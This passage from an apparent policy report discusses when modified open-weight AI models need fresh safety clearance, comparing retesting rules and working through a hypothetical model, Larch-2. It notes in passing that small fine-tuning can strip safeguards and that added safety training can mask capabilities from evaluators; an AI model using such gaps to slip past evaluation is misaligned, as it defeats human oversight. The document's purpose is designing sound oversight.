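Users can make compressed copies too. After Meta released Muse Spark Open, the software company Unsloth AI published compressed copies as *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*. A mandate can't realistically require a new clearance for each copy. But compressing a model takes far less computing than training it, so the evaluator could make the most common compressed versions and include them in the original test. If the developer plans to publish compressed copies, it should submit them with the full weights so that the clearance can list all their hashes.

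### When a change needs a new test

A law could require retesting after any change, after any change not on a list of exemptions, after a measured change in behaviour, or after a certain amount of added training compute. Existing and proposed rules use versions of these ideas.

The FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary 180 days to write criteria for a "substantial modification", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary*. A developer that substantially modified a covered model would have to publish a new transparency report by the time it deployed the new version. But the developer would write that report itself, and the summary mentions no new outside test.

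The Act's compute threshold would include the original training and any later substantial modification, so extra training could bring a model just below 10^26 operations under the law. But if the criteria ignored small modifications, a developer might be able to make many of them without adding to the counted total.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting its risks no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed what the model can do. If the cause is a deliberate change, they must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. That timing suits open-weight models, but the developer makes the first judgement about whether a change matters.

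Under guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

The FDA offers another approach, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. The manufacturer of a medical device can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. For AI software, the plan describes the intended changes, the tests that each must pass, and their likely benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but a change outside the plan needs one if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

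### Larch-2 under each rule

Suppose Larch-2 took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and has just received clearance. Its developer gives it another week of safety training on 500 H100 chips, then compresses it to 4 bits. If each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the extra training comes to:

500 chips × 604,800 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.2 × 10^23 operations

That is 0.06% of the original compute, and would cost about $252,000 at $3 per chip-hour.

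| Rule | Does the new version need a full retest? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any change | Yes, which might take another 30 days and $1.2 million to $5 million | Discourages late fixes, including good ones |
| List of exempt changes | Yes, unless the list includes both safety training and 4-bit compression | A developer could call almost any training "safety training" |
| Measured change in behaviour | Only if a short check finds a meaningful difference | A short check can miss small changes |
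| Added compute, with the EU's one-third line | No | Misses cheap training that makes a model more dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act | No, though the developer may have to publish a new report | No outsider has to check the new version |
| EU code | Probably not, unless the developer has reason to doubt its earlier assessment | The developer judges its own change |
| FDA-style plan | No, if the plan included both changes and the new version passes the agreed tests | Can't cover changes nobody expected |

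The compute rule is the weakest of these. Larch-2's developer could run all 500 chips for more than ten years before reaching a third of the original compute, even though a few dozen examples were enough to remove safeguards in the experiments described earlier.

Checking the model's behaviour is more useful, provided the evaluator first removes the refusals from both versions. Otherwise, the extra safety training could hide what the new version can do. Charnock and colleagues suggest that their lowest level of access, which can include a version without refusals, might be enough to evaluate a minor update.

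The check can also be fairly precise, because two versions of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. If their results have a correlation of 0.8 and each version scores about 50% on the same 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference is:

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) ÷ 200) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

The evaluator could therefore reliably distinguish a change of about 4.5 points from chance. It should compare each new version with the one that passed the full test, not with the latest approved update, so that small increases can't build up unnoticed.

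The original adversarial fine-tuning also gives some reassurance. If the evaluator spent $1 million trying to make Larch-2 dangerous and failed, another $252,000 of ordinary training is less likely to make it dangerous. But the developer may have better data than the evaluator, and an attacker who downloads the new version can add their own training to the developer's. A thorough first test is therefore a good reason to replace a full retest with a short check, but the check is still needed.

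The best rule for open weights would combine the hash, an FDA-style plan and the behaviour check. A file that matched the hash could be published at once. A changed file could be published if the approved plan covered its changes and the evaluator's check found no meaningful increase in dangerous ability. Any other change to the weights would need a new submission. The evaluator could approve a fix to the template or file format after confirming that the weights were the same. The FDA lets device makers run the agreed tests themselves, but device makers can usually correct a faulty update later. Developers usually can't do that with open weights, so the evaluator should run the check before the upload.

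Hugging Face and the cloud companies could compare hashes automatically when a developer uploads a covered model, and hold back any file that doesn't match until the evaluator confirms the change.
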